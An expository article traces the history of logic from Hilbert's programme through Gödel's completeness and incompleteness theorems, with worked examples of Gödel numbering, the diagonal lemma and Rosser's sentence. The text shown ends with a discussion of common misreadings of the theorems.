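# From Gödel's incompleteness theorems to Church and Turing: how the limits of logic led to the theory of computation

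## What did mathematicians ask of logic in the 1920s?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems people or machines can solve by following fixed rules. It grew out of a few papers published between 1931 and 1936. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that formal arithmetic, if it is free of contradiction, contains sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. Alonzo Church in Princeton and Alan Turing in Cambridge then proved independently that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every formula of logic, whether it is universally true. To do so, they had to define a mechanical procedure, and their definitions became the starting point of theoretical computer science. The questions all three answered came largely from David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, and his colleagues in Göttingen.

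Hilbert came to logic through geometry. In lectures from 1902, quoted in Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, he demanded that a system of axioms be complete, independent (no axiom follows from the others) and consistent. Consistency soon became the pressing matter, because Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction in set theory: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly if it is not. Other reasoning about the infinite might also lead to contradictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert proposed in 1921 that mathematicians first write all of mathematics in axiomatic, symbolic form, and then prove, using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of signs, that it can never produce a contradiction.

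### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference exact enough that anyone can check a proof mechanically, without knowing what the symbols mean. Here is a very small one. Its language has three signs: a stroke, a plus and an equals sign. It has one axiom, which is line 1 below, and two rules. Rule A adds a stroke to the first group and a stroke to the last. Rule B adds a stroke to the middle group and a stroke to the last. A proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or comes from an earlier line by a rule. These four lines prove that two plus three is five:

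```
1.   |+|=||          axiom
2.   ||+|=|||        from 1 by rule A
3.   ||+||=||||      from 2 by rule B
4.   ||+|||=|||||    from 3 by rule B
```

A clerk who had never heard of addition could check this. One can also reason about the system from outside. The axiom has the same number of strokes on each side of the equals sign, and each rule adds one stroke to each side. Every provable line therefore has equal numbers of strokes on both sides, so no proof ends in "one plus one is three". This argument depends only on the shapes of the lines, yet it covers infinitely many proofs. Hilbert wanted roughly this kind of argument to show that no proof in arithmetic, and then in the rest of mathematics, ends in 1 ≠ 1.

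### First-order logic and Gödel's completeness theorem

First-order logic is the main formal system in what follows. Its formulas contain variables for objects (x, y), predicate letters (Fx for "x is F", Lxy for "x stands in the relation L to y"), the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and the quantifiers ∀x (for every x) and ∃x (there is an x). The quantifiers range only over objects; a logic that also quantifies over properties is second-order.

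The predicate letters have no fixed meaning. To interpret a formula, one chooses a non-empty collection of objects, the domain, and decides which objects each predicate applies to. A formula is satisfiable if it is true under at least one interpretation and valid if it is true under all of them. For example, ∀x(Fx ∨ ¬Fx) is valid, while ∃xFx is satisfiable but not valid, since F might apply to nothing. The formula ∃y∀xLxy → ∀x∃yLxy is also valid, because if everything stands in L to one particular thing, then everything stands in L to something. Its converse is not valid, because if the objects are the whole numbers and L means "is less than", every number is less than some number, but no number exceeds them all.

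A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation, including infinite ones, whereas a proof is a finite list of lines. Hilbert and his former student Wilhelm Ackermann set out axioms and rules for first-order logic in their 1928 textbook. Whatever these axioms prove is valid, because the axioms are valid and the rules preserve validity. Whether they prove every valid formula was an open question. *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (Dean, 2020) quotes Hilbert and Ackermann's admission that they knew "purely empirically" that the axioms had always sufficed.

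Gödel settled the question in his 1929 doctoral dissertation, published in revised form in 1930. His completeness theorem is that every valid formula of first-order logic is provable. He proved it in an equivalent form: every formula is either satisfiable or refutable, meaning that its negation has a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) works through the case of a formula ∀x∃yψ(x,y), where ψ contains no quantifiers. The proof uses an endless supply of names x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on to build a growing list of conditions, starting with ψ(x₀,x₁), then ψ(x₀,x₁) ∧ ψ(x₁,x₂), and so on. For each stage, the system can prove that the original formula implies the existence of objects that meet the conditions. Each stage has no quantifiers, so a finite check settles whether it can be true.

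If some stage cannot be true, the system proves its negation and from that refutes the original formula. Otherwise, every stage can be true, but in only finitely many ways, each of which extends a way of making the previous stage true. These ways therefore form an infinite tree in which every point has finitely many branches. Such a tree must contain an infinite path, which describes an interpretation, with x₀, x₁, x₂ … as its objects, in which the whole formula holds.

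The appeal to an infinite path goes beyond the finite reasoning that Hilbert allowed in consistency proofs. Gödel later remarked that the theorem was an almost trivial consequence of work published in 1923 by the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem, and that logicians had missed it because they distrusted non-finite reasoning.

The theorem also matters for calculation, because it provides half of a method for recognising validity. Proofs are finite strings of signs, so one can write them out in order of length and check each in turn. This search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but if the formula is not valid, the search may run for ever, and the searcher will never learn from it that no proof exists.

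### Consistency, completeness and decidability

Hilbert's circle hoped for all three of these properties, which are easy to confuse. Whether each one holds is a separate question for pure logic and for a theory, which is logic plus axioms about some subject such as the whole numbers.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The Göttingen group had a short proof that pure logic is consistent, which Franks describes in *David Hilbert's contributions to logical theory*. They erased the quantifiers and variables, so that each predicate letter stood alone, and gave each letter the value 0 or 1. They read "or" as multiplication and "not" as 1 − x. Every axiom then equals 0 whatever the values of the letters, and the rules of inference preserve this, so every theorem equals 0. The negation of a theorem therefore equals 1 and cannot be a theorem.

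Arithmetic was much harder, because its axioms require an infinite domain. Hilbert nevertheless told the International Congress of Mathematicians at Bologna in 1928 that Ackermann and the Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann had already proved number theory consistent. He was mistaken, and von Neumann later found the flaw in Ackermann's proof. According to IMA's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), Hilbert probably believed by 1928 that his side was heading for complete victory in the dispute over foundations.

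Completeness has two meanings. A logic is complete if it proves every valid formula, and Gödel showed that first-order logic is complete in this sense. A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Pure logic is not complete in this second sense, and it should not be, because logic alone should not settle how many objects there are. Ackermann's example was ∃xFx → ∀xFx, "if anything is F, everything is". With its quantifiers erased it becomes F → F, which always has the value 0, so logic does not prove its negation. Logic does not prove the formula either, because it is false in a domain of two objects only one of which is F.

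Arithmetic, by contrast, has one intended domain, the whole numbers, and every arithmetical sentence is either true or false of them. Hilbert hoped for axioms that would prove or refute each of these sentences, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem ended that hope in 1931.

A problem is decidable if one effective method answers every instance of it correctly. For both pure logic and arithmetic, the problem is to determine whether the system proves a given formula. If a theory has finitely many axioms A₁ to Aₙ, then a sentence B follows from them exactly when the formula (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → B is valid. A decision method for pure logic would therefore decide every such theory. Dean reports that Hilbert and Ackermann illustrated this with an example from geometry. In 1899 Hilbert had used an involved algebraic construction to show that a theorem of Pascal's does not follow from certain axioms. With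 a decision method, a routine calculation would have been enough.

### The Entscheidungsproblem

*Entscheidungsproblem* is German for "decision problem". Heinrich Behmann, a student of Hilbert's, probably coined the name. He first used it in public in a 1921 talk, which Mancosu and Zach (2015) published in *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 lecture on the decision problem*. Behmann compared proving theorems in a formal system to playing chess, where the rules determine which moves are allowed but not how to choose a good one. He wanted rules for that choice too, "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation", and added that a machine might one day do the work.

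Hilbert and Ackermann stated the decision problem in 1928 in the form that became standard. The problem is to find a procedure that decides "by means of finitely many operations" whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid or, alternatively, satisfiable. The two versions are equivalent because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Church and Turing asked instead whether a formula is provable, which is equivalent to asking whether it is valid, by Gödel's completeness theorem.

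Hilbert and Ackermann called the decision problem, or Entscheidungsproblem, the main problem of mathematical logic. Jacques Herbrand, a French logician who worked on several special cases, called it "the most general problem of mathematics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* gives two reasons for this view. A mathematician who fails to find a proof does not know whether no proof exists or the search was poor, and a decision method would settle which. Such a method would also settle whether a system is consistent, since one could test whether it proves a contradiction. Both reasons reflected Hilbert's conviction, which he repeated from 1900 to 1930, that mathematicians can answer every definite mathematical question, if only by proving that the task is impossible.

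Others doubted that such a method could exist. Behmann himself had said that it would turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Hermann Weyl, another of Hilbert's students, wrote in 1927 that nobody would ever discover it. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy said in 1928 that he did not expect such a method to exist and was glad of it. Von Neumann also suspected that the problem had no solution but admitted he had "no clue whatsoever" how to prove that.

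### The cases already solved

The optimists could point to a growing list of successes. The simplest is propositional logic, the part of logic without quantifiers, where a truth table decides every formula. Take ((P → Q) ∧ ¬Q) → ¬P, the principle that if P implies Q and Q is false, then P is false. There are two letters and so four cases:

| P | Q | P → Q | ¬Q | (P → Q) ∧ ¬Q | ¬P | whole formula |
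|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | F | F | F | T |
| T | F | F | T | F | F | T |
| F | T | T | F | F | T | T |
| F | F | T | T | T | T | T |

The last column contains only T, so the formula is valid. A formula with n letters needs 2ⁿ rows, which soon becomes too many to write out as n grows, but the method always ends.

In 1915 the German logician Leopold Löwenheim showed that first-order formulas containing only one-place predicates are decidable too. Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays found a simple way to show this in 1922–23. With k predicates there are at most 2ᵏ kinds of object, according to which predicates apply. Objects of the same kind satisfy the same formulas of this sort, so if a formula fails anywhere, it fails in a domain of at most 2ᵏ objects. For example, (∀x(Fx → Gx) ∧ ∃xFx) → ∃xGx has two predicates, which give four kinds of object: F-and-G, F only, G only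 and neither. At least one kind must occur, which leaves fifteen cases. If the premises hold, something is F and nothing is F only, so something is F-and-G and the conclusion holds. The formula is therefore true in all fifteen cases, which makes it valid.

Formulas with relations are harder, but Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel dealt with one large class of them in 1928. Their method decides whether a formula is satisfiable if it begins with "there is" quantifiers, continues with "for every" quantifiers and has no others. If such a formula is true in some domain, it remains true when we keep only the objects that serve as examples for the opening quantifiers, because a claim about all objects still holds when there are fewer of them. So one need only check domains no larger than the number of opening quantifiers.

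All of these methods reduce an infinite range of interpretations to a finite check, which cannot work for every formula. For example, a formula might require that L never relates an object to itself, that L is transitive (Lxy and Lyz together give Lxz), and that L relates every object to something. These conditions can be satisfied together, but only in an infinite domain.

Some theories of infinite domains did prove decidable. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, gave a decision method for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. His method removes quantifiers one at a time. For instance, the formula ∃x(y = x + x) becomes "2 divides y". To test the sentence that every y equals x + x or x + x + 1 for some x, one removes the inner quantifier, which leaves the claim that every number has remainder 0 or 1 on division by 2. A finite check confirms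 this claim. Because the axioms prove every step, Presburger's theory is complete as well as decidable. Adding multiplication must have looked like the natural next step at the time.

### Methods, lists and the diagonal argument

None of these authors needed to define "method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes what logicians informally mean by an effective method. It consists of finitely many exact instructions that, if carried out without error, give the result in finitely many steps. A person with pencil and paper could follow them without insight or ingenuity. This description is clear enough to recognise a method when somebody produces one, so a positive answer to the Entscheidungsproblem would not have needed a more precise definition.

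A negative answer is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Proving it requires an exact definition of a method, which the Göttingen group did not have, and the phrase "no insight or ingenuity" is too loose to serve as one.

There was, however, a technique for proving that a list leaves something out. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, published it in 1891. Suppose that someone offers a list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s and says that it contains them all. Here are the first five digits of the first five sequences:

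| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Sequence 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal begins 0 1 1 1 0. Changing every digit along it gives a new infinite sequence that begins 1 0 0 0 1. This sequence differs from the first sequence on the list at the first digit, from the second at the second digit, and so on. It is therefore not on the list, and the same argument shows that any other list also leaves out a sequence.

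There must therefore be infinite sequences of digits that no method produces. A method's instructions are a finite text, and one can list all finite texts by length and then alphabetically, but the infinite sequences of digits cannot be listed. This argument does not show whether a problem that mathematicians care about, such as validity, is unsolvable. Proving a particular problem unsolvable requires an exact definition of a method, a first problem that provably no method solves, and a way to carry the result over to other problems.

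A reduction translates one problem into another by a computable procedure, so that a method for solving the second would also solve the first. Validity reduces to satisfiability because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. So if no method decides validity, none decides satisfiability either.

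## How did Gödel show that arithmetic has sentences it can neither prove nor refute?

In 1930, after proving his completeness theorem, Gödel was trying to derive the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, from that of arithmetic, and not to refute Hilbert. According to Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, this required a formula of arithmetic defining which arithmetical sentences are true, and Gödel discovered that no such formula exists. Arithmetic can, however, define which sentences have a proof from given axioms. Truth and provability must therefore differ, and if every provable sentence is true, some true sentence has no proof.

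Gödel announced the result at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and published the full paper in January 1931. B. Meltzer later translated it as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (1962). The paper concerns one formal system, which Gödel called P. Its logic comes from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Gödel added axioms for the whole numbers: zero is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and the principle of induction holds. He was looking for a sentence independent of P, meaning that P neither proves nor refutes it. To find one, he turned statements about P's formulas and proofs into statements about whole numbers, which P can express.

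### Coding formulas as numbers

Gödel gave each basic sign of P an odd number:

| Sign | 0 | f | ~ | ∨ | Π | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | zero | the successor of | not | or | for all | bracket | bracket |
| Number | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

Variables for numbers get the primes above 13 (17, 19, 23 and so on). Variables for classes of numbers get the squares of those primes, variables for classes of classes get the cubes, and so on.

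Gödel coded a string of signs as one number by taking the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 … in order, raising each to the number of the sign in that place, and multiplying the results. The sign f, meaning "the successor of", has the number 3, and 0 has the number 1, so the numeral for one, f0, has the code 2³ · 3¹ = 24. The numeral for two, ff0, has the code 2³ · 3³ · 5¹ = 1080. Logicians now call such a code a Gödel number. It can always be decoded, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The exponents in 2³ · 3³ · 5¹ are 3, 3 and 1, which give back ff0. Not every number is a code. For example, 16 = 2⁴ is not a code because no sign has the number 4, and 10 = 2 · 5 is not a code because it skips the prime 3.

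A proof is a list of formulas, and Gödel coded it in the same way, using the codes of the formulas as exponents. A sign, a string of signs and a list of formulas never share a code, because signs have odd numbers, strings have even numbers in which the exponent of 2 is odd, and lists have even numbers in which the exponent of 2 is even.

The numbers soon become enormous. P has no equals sign, so "0 = 0" abbreviates the formula for "every class containing 0 contains 0". *Godel's first Incompleteness Proof*, an annotated translation of the 1931 paper, gives this formula in sixteen signs, and the formula's code is about 2 × 10¹⁰¹⁵. Nobody needs to write such numbers out. The coding matters because it turns operations on strings into operations on numbers. For instance, putting the sign f in front of a numeral becomes a function that takes 2 (the code of the one-sign string 0) to 24, 24 to 1080,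 and 1080 to 189,000.

### Primitive recursive functions

Gödel needed to show that these operations on codes are simple enough for P to handle. He did this with a class of functions that he called "recursive" and that logicians now call primitive recursive, because they later defined a wider class. The starting points are the constant functions and the successor function x + 1. (Modern definitions also include the projections, which pick one number out of several.) There are two ways to build new functions from old ones. One is to substitute functions into one another. The other is to fix the value at 0 and then give a rule that computes the value at k + 1 from k and the value at k. Addition and multiplication both arise in this way:

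```
0 + x = x                 0 · x = 0
(k + 1) + x = (k + x) + 1     (k + 1) · x = (k · x) + x
```

Applying the rule repeatedly gives 2 · 3 = (1 · 3) + 3 = ((0 · 3) + 3) + 3 = 6. Powers and factorials come from multiplication by the same pattern. A primitive recursive function always gives a value, because each recursion counts down to 0 in a number of steps known at the start.

A relation between numbers is primitive recursive if some primitive recursive function has the value 0 exactly when the relation holds. Gödel proved that applying "not", "or" and "and" to primitive recursive relations produces other primitive recursive relations, and so does asking whether some number up to a given limit satisfies such a relation. The first example in his paper is divisibility, where x is divisible by y if x = y · z for some z no greater than x. To test whether 12 is divisible by 5, one tries each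 z from 0 to 12.

He then wrote 45 definitions, each building on earlier ones. They run from divisibility and "x is a prime number" through "x is a variable", "x is a formula" and "x is an axiom" to number 45, "x is a proof of the formula y". To check this last relation, one factorises x to recover a list of formulas, then checks that each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and that the last has the code y. Every search involved has a limit that one can calculate in advance. For example, a string is a formula if some sequence of steps builds it up from its simplest parts, so Gödel had to calculate, from the length of the string, how large the code of the shortest such sequence could be.

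Definition 46, "x is a provable formula", differs in requiring only that some y be a proof of x, with no limit on y. A short formula might have only very long proofs, and the definition gives no point at which to stop searching. Gödel remarked that 46 is the only one of his concepts that he could not assert to be recursive. He did not rule out that some other method could decide provability.

### Representing facts about numbers in the system

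The rest of the argument is easier to follow in modern notation. Let F be a formal system for arithmetic, and write n̄ for the numeral of n, so that 2̄ is ff0. A formula R(x, y) represents a relation in F if, for all numbers m and n, F proves R(m̄, n̄) when the relation holds between m and n, and proves ¬R(m̄, n̄) when it does not.

Take the relation "x + 1 = y" in a system with the axioms x + 0 = x and x + fy = f(x + y). It holds between 2 and 3, and F proves this:

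```
ff0 + f0  =  f(ff0 + 0)     by the second axiom
          =  fff0           by the first axiom
```

The relation does not hold between 2 and 2, and F proves that too. If ff0 + f0 equaled ff0, then fff0 would equal ff0. Different numbers have different successors, so one can remove an f from both sides twice. This leaves f0 = 0, which is impossible because zero is not a successor.

In Proposition V, Gödel stated that P represents every primitive recursive relation, but he only outlined the proof. It follows the way each function is built and shows that P can carry out every step of the calculation. Recursion is the difficult step, because a calculation by recursion is a sequence of values. P has variables of higher type that can stand for sequences, but a language with only addition and multiplication of whole numbers has no such variables.

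According to Zach, von Neumann asked Gödel at Königsberg whether independent sentences could be found in number theory itself, and Gödel then devised a way to encode a whole sequence in two numbers, n and d. Dividing n by 1 + d leaves the first term as the remainder, dividing n by 1 + 2d leaves the second, and so on. For example, n = 67 and d = 2 give the divisors 3, 5 and 7 and the remainders 1, 2 and 4, which are the first powers of 2. The Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about division, guarantees that suitable n and d exist for every finite sequence. Arithmetic can therefore express "2 to the power x is y" with only addition, multiplication and logic, by stating that there are n and d such that the first remainder is 1, each of the next x remainders is twice the one before it, and the remainder in place x + 1 is y. Presburger's arithmetic lacks multiplication and cannot express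 this, so his decision method does not conflict with Gödel's theorem.

Smith, in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, points out that the 1931 paper does not fully prove this step for purely arithmetical formulas. Later logicians supplied a full proof and found that very little arithmetic is needed. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no induction, already represents every primitive recursive relation.

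The most important application is the formula Prf(y, x), which represents "y is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code x". Let Prov(x) be ∃yPrf(y, x), meaning "some number codes a proof of the formula with code x", and write ⌜A⌝ for the numeral of A's Gödel number. If F proves A, then some number m codes the proof, so F proves Prf(m̄, ⌜A⌝) and hence Prov(⌜A⌝). If F does not prove A, then F can prove of each particular number that it does not code a proof of A, but F may be unable to prove the general statement ¬Prov(⌜A⌝).

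### The diagonal lemma

Gödel opened his paper with an informal version of the argument. He listed all formulas with one free variable and called the nth one R(n). He then considered the numbers n for which the system does not prove the sentence formed by putting the numeral for n into R(n). This pairs the nth item on a list with the number n, as Cantor's argument does. The system can express provability, so some formula on the list, say R(q), expresses this property of n. Putting the numeral for q into R(q) gives a sentence that is true exactly if the system does not prove it. If everything the system proves is true, the system cannot prove this sentence, because the sentence would be false if it did. The sentence is therefore true, so its negation is false and the system cannot prove that either.

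The rest of the paper replaces the assumption that every provable sentence is true with a weaker one about the system's proofs alone. Textbooks now isolate the central trick as the diagonal lemma. It uses the sign ↔, "if and only if":

*Let F be a formal system that represents every primitive recursive function, and let A(x) be a formula with one free variable. Then there is a sentence D such that F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).*

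The proof depends on a function d that applies a formula to its own code. If n is the code of a formula B(x), then d(n) is the code of the sentence B(n̄). For example, if B(x) expresses that x is even, then d(n) is the code of the sentence that n is even. To calculate d(n), one decodes n, replaces the variable by the numeral for n and codes the result. These steps are all primitive recursive, so F has a formula Diag(x, y) that represents d, meaning that for each n, F proves that d(n) is the only y for which Diag(n̄, y) holds.

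Now let B(x) be the formula ∃y(Diag(x, y) ∧ A(y)), which expresses that d(x) has the property A. Let b be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(b̄). By the definition of d, the number d(b) is the code of D itself. The lemma follows in four lines:

```
D is the sentence    ∃y(Diag(b̄, y) ∧ A(y))
F proves             ∀y(Diag(b̄, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝)
so F proves          D ↔ ∃y(y = ⌜D⌝ ∧ A(y))
and therefore        D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)
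```

Gödel built only the one sentence he needed. Logicians often credit the general lemma to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had introduced Gödel to logic. Smith argues that Carnap's 1934 book proves something slightly different, that D and A(⌜D⌝) are either both true or both false, whereas the lemma above concerns what F can prove. Carnap's version is enough to show that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, a theorem the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published in 1933. If some formula True(x) did define it, applying Carnap's result to ¬True(x) would give a sentence that is true exactly if it is not true.

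### Neither G nor its negation

Apply the lemma to the formula ¬Prov(x). The result is a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of F, for which

```
F proves   G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)
```

People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against taking this literally, because the lemma guarantees only that G and the statement that G is unprovable have the same truth value. G itself states that no whole number stands in a certain complicated arithmetical relation to another particular number. Gödel also answered the worry that such a sentence is circular. His sentence states that the formula produced by a specific substitution is unprovable, and this formula turns out only afterwards, "in some way by accident", to be the sentence itself.

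Suppose F proves G. Then some number m codes the proof, so F proves Prf(m̄, ⌜G⌝) and therefore Prov(⌜G⌝). But F also proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) from G and the equivalence, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Now suppose that F is consistent and proves ¬G. By the equivalence, F proves Prov(⌜G⌝), that is, "some number codes a proof of G". No number does, as the previous paragraph showed. Since F represents the proof relation, it proves that 0 does not code a proof of G, that 1 does not, that 2 does not, and so on for every number. F therefore proves that some number codes a proof of G, and also rules out each number individually. This is odd but not a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these results, so F cannot combine them all to prove that no number codes a proof of G.

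Gödel therefore assumed more than consistency. A system is ω-consistent (ω stands for the sequence of whole numbers) if it never proves ∃xA(x) for a formula A(x) while also proving ¬A(n̄) for every number n. An ω-consistent system is also consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every formula. If F is ω-consistent, it cannot prove ¬G, so G is independent of F.

A consistent system need not be ω-consistent. For example, we can extend any consistent theory of arithmetic with a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. If A(x) is "x = c", the new theory proves ¬A(n̄) for every n, but it also proves that something equals c, namely c itself. The new theory is still consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms. Replacing c in that proof with a number large enough to satisfy those axioms would give a contradiction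 in the original theory.

Gödel gave another example, the system F with ¬G added as an axiom. If this led to a contradiction, F would prove G, which it does not. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, but it proves that some number codes a proof of G while also proving, for each particular number, that it does not. By the completeness theorem, a consistent system has an interpretation in which all its axioms are true. Any such interpretation of this system must contain extra objects that come after all the ordinary whole numbers, and one of them satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of G" without coding any actual proof.

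If F is consistent, no number codes a proof of G. That is what G states, so G is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

Adding G to F as a new axiom does not make the system complete. The proof relation of the enlarged system is still primitive recursive, so the same construction yields another sentence independent of it. Gödel proved his theorem for P with any primitive recursive set of added axioms, as long as the resulting system is ω-consistent. He also noted that it holds for the standard axioms of set theory.

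### Rosser's sentence

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser, a former student of Church's, showed that plain consistency is enough. He kept Gödel's method but changed the sentence. Let Prov*(x) be the formula "some y codes a proof of x, and no number smaller than y codes a proof of the negation of x". In a consistent system, exactly the provable formulas have this property, because no formula has a proof if its negation has one. But the system may be able to prove different things about this property and about provability. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬Prov*(x) gives a sentence R that F proves equivalent to the statement that for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code.

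Suppose that F is consistent and proves R, and let m be the code of the proof. Since F is consistent, it has no proof of ¬R, and F can prove that none of the finitely many numbers below m codes such a proof. F therefore proves Prov*(⌜R⌝), which is equivalent to ¬R. This contradicts the assumption that F is consistent.

Suppose instead that F is consistent and proves ¬R, and let m be the code of this proof. Since F is consistent, it does not prove R, so no number up to m codes a proof of R. F can prove this case by case, and so proves that any code of a proof of R is larger than m. F also proves that m codes a proof of ¬R. It therefore proves that for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code. This statement is equivalent to R, so F proves both R and ¬R, contradicting its consistency.

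Rosser's sentence avoids the difficulty with ω-consistency because F has to prove only finitely many cases one by one, and a single general argument covers all larger numbers. Rosser left out some steps in 1936, and Hilbert and Bernays gave a fuller version of his argument in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* in 1939. With Rosser's improvement, the first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic has independent sentences.

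### The second incompleteness theorem

A system that proves a contradiction proves every sentence, including 0 = f0, which means "zero equals one". The sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = f0⌝), or Con(F) for short, therefore expresses the consistency of F. The second incompleteness theorem is that if F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, F does not prove Con(F).

The first half of the earlier argument showed that if F is consistent, it does not prove G. If F can carry out this argument itself, it proves Con(F) → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), and hence Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

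The work lies in showing that F can prove the implication. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb picked out three properties of Prov that are sufficient. If F proves A, it proves Prov(⌜A⌝). F also proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. Finally, F proves that if A is provable, then Prov(⌜A⌝) is provable too, which amounts to proving within F that Löb's first property holds. The argument then runs as follows:

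```
1.  F proves  G → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)
2.  F proves  Prov(⌜G⌝) → Prov(⌜¬Prov(⌜G⌝)⌝)
3.  F proves  Prov(⌜G⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜G⌝)⌝)
4.  F proves  Prov(⌜G⌝) → Prov(⌜0 = f0⌝)
5.  F proves  Con(F) → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)
6.  F proves  Con(F) → G
```

Line 1 is half of the equivalence from the diagonal lemma. Line 2 follows from line 1 by Löb's first two properties, and line 3 is his third. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, because if G is provable, so are some sentence and its negation, and from these F can derive 0 = f0. Line 5 is the contrapositive of line 4, and line 6 follows from line 5 by the diagonal lemma's equivalence.

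Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem. He promised the details in a second part of the paper, which he never wrote because other logicians soon accepted the result. Von Neumann found the theorem independently after hearing Gödel speak at Königsberg and sent him a sketch, but by then Gödel had also obtained it and published an abstract. The first complete proof appeared in Hilbert and Bernays's 1939 volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernays wrote most of it.

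The second incompleteness theorem depends on how one expresses consistency. Suppose we replace Prov with Rosser's Prov*. F proves that zero is not equal to one, so by the second half of Rosser's argument, F also proves ¬Prov*(⌜0 = f0⌝). If F is consistent, this sentence and Con(F) are both true. But proving it is no evidence that F is consistent, because Prov* by definition excludes any formula whose negation has an earlier proof. Löb's properties rule out formulas like Prov*.

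### What remained of Hilbert's programme

A proof of Con(F) in F would not have reassured anyone, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Hilbert planned to prove consistency by elementary, finite reasoning instead, but a strong system normally contains that reasoning too. If finite reasoning could prove arithmetic consistent, and arithmetic can reproduce all finite reasoning, then arithmetic would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

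The argument therefore depends on whether formal systems such as P can reproduce all finite reasoning, and Hilbert had never defined exactly what counts as finite. In 1931 Gödel was cautious, writing that "there might conceivably be finite proofs which cannot be stated in P". Zach reports in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory* that von Neumann and Herbrand were quicker to conclude that no finite consistency proof of arithmetic is possible, and that Gödel soon came to agree. This conclusion is now standard, though it rests on a judgement about what Hilbert meant as well as on the theorem.

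The theorem does not rule out consistency proofs by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond the ordinary whole numbers and that arithmetic itself cannot reproduce. His work opened up proof theory, in which logicians measure how strong a system is by the principles they need to prove it consistent. The theorem also left Gödel's completeness theorem for pure logic intact and the Entscheidungsproblem open.

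### Two misreadings

Gödel's theorem is that for every suitable system there is a true sentence that it does not prove, and the sentence changes with the system. The common summary that he found truths no system can prove is wrong, since any sentence is provable in a system that has it as an axiom. Gödel noted that the independent sentences he had constructed for P become provable when one adds variables of higher type.

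The popular summary is still partly right. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, some arithmetical truths cannot be proved from them, even though these axioms are more than enough for ordinary mathematics. To prove such a truth, mathematicians would need principles beyond those they now generally accept.

It is also common to read the theorem as covering every theory. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, begins with the statement that "no formal system of mathematics" can ever be complete. That is too broad. The theorem has three conditions: the system must be consistent, someone must be able to check its proofs mechanically, and it must contain a small amount of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. Each condition is necessary, as these complete theories show:

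| Complete theory | Why the theorem does not apply |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers with addition only (Presburger, 1929) | It has no multiplication |
| Positive whole numbers with multiplication only (Skolem, 1930) | It has no addition |
| Real numbers with addition and multiplication (Tarski, 1948) | It cannot define which real numbers are whole |
| A theory whose only axiom is that all objects are equal | It is too weak to express arithmetic |
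| All true sentences of arithmetic, taken as axioms | Nobody can check mechanically what is an axiom |
| Any inconsistent theory | It proves every sentence |

The fourth example comes from Dowek's *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023). In the third, the theory of the real numbers cannot code formulas and proofs because it has no formula that picks out the whole numbers. This is the most surprising example, since the real numbers include the whole numbers and one might expect their theory to be harder.

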